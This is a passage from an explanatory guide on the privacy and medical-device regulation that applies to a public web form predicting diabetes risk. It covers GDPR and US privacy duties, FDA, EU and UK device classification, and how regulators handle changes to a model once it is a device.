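- tell visitors who runs the form, what it does with their values and how long it keeps them;
- collect only what the prediction needs;
- let people see and correct their data, and in many cases have it erased;
- sign a data-processing contract with the hosting company and any error-reporting service;
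- assess the risks in writing beforehand if they are likely to be high, as they normally are with health data on a large scale;
- report a data breach to the authorities, within 72 hours under the text adopted in 2016, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Erasure becomes complicated if the clinic retrains the model on its visitors' data. Breck and colleagues recommend testing that a deletion request reaches the training data and any model that learned from it. For a logistic regression, that means retraining without the person's row.

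The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. A clinic could break this rule by refusing appointments based only on the score, but a page that suggests a blood test probably wouldn't.

The United States has no single privacy law for health data. The best-known law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors who handle data for them. A hospital that runs a diabetes form falls under it, and so does the company that hosts the form. They have to limit who sees the data, protect it and notify patients of breaches. A hobbyist's public form usually falls outside HIPAA, but the Federal Trade Commission can still act against misleading privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule covers some health apps. The commission first used that rule in 2023, against GoodRx, which had shared users' health information with advertising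 companies. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act generally requires consent to collect more health data than the requested service needs. A developer can avoid one common violation by keeping advertising trackers off the page.

### When the form is a medical device

Even a web page can legally be a medical device. Whether it is one depends mainly on what the form is for and who uses it, and a disclaimer does little to change that.

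In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software giving recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device. A public form that tells visitors to have a blood test therefore appears to qualify. But the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk software, and its published list includes programs that use age, sex and behavioural risk factors to pass on screening advice from well-known authorities. The diabetes form would be hard to fit into that category because it uses laboratory results and gets its answer from the developer's own model. A questionnaire that applied a national screening guideline would be much easier to fit.

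The same model has an easier route if only clinicians use it. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, raw signals from tests or patterns of repeated measurements. A single glucose result is acceptable, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are not.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
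3. It supports the clinician's judgement without replacing it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently.

One of the FDA's examples, which resembles the diabetes model, is software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this software if it meets the other conditions, even though it gives only one answer. If the software predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, the agency would treat it as a device, partly because the doctor would have little time to question the result.

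For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends describing the method, the training data and the validation results in plain language, and pointing out missing inputs. A page for doctors would therefore have to state that the model was trained on data from 768 Pima women. The pedigree function could be an obstacle because hardly any clinic uses it and the FDA expects inputs with well-accepted medical relevance.

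EU law takes a broader view and counts software intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease as a medical device, whether it is for patients or clinicians. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from the MDCG, a group representing the member states, gives the example of software that calculates a patient's risk of prostate cancer from age, ultrasound findings and laboratory measurements. It adds that a low risk of harm doesn't take software out of the definition. The guidance isn't binding, and *Software*, from the Finnish regulator Fimea, makes the manufacturer responsible for assessing each case.

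The risk class determines how much outside scrutiny a device needs. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes the EU rule that puts software in class IIa or higher if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A diabetes form that leads to a blood test could well meet that condition, in which case an independent body must approve it and the developer can't just declare that it complies.

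The UK regulator, the MHRA, considers whether users can check the calculation. Its *Clinical calculators* treats a simple sum of points as unlikely to be a device, and a calculation that needs a scientific calculator as likely to be one. It also says to take the intended users' numeracy into account. The diabetes model uses the exponential function, so it falls into the second group. Labelling the form "for educational purposes only" doesn't stop it from counting as a device if it performs the calculation, and filling it in automatically from patient records makes it more likely to count as one. A developer who replaced the model with a short points score might fall outside the UK rules, but the EU definition could still apply.

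### Changing a model that is a device

Releasing a regulated form requires more than a clinician's approval. In the United States, many devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* doesn't require a new evaluation for minor product changes. But a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k), as does a major change in intended use, according to a statement by the agency's then commissioner quoted by Healthcare Dive.

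The team has to judge whether a retrained model that changes the advice for 3% of users crosses that threshold, and document its reasons. If the team retrained the model every three months, it would have to do this four times a year.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can have planned changes reviewed in advance. The manufacturer lists the changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews this plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each. A plan for the diabetes form might cover retraining with the same eight inputs, followed by the hidden trial and fixed limits on how many people change category. Adding a question about smoking, or offering the form to men, would fall outside the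 plan.

In the UK, the NHS guide *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* advises that any change to the stated purpose needs review by the independent body that approved the device, if it has one. Opening a form built for clinic staff to the public would be such a change, even if the model file stayed the same.
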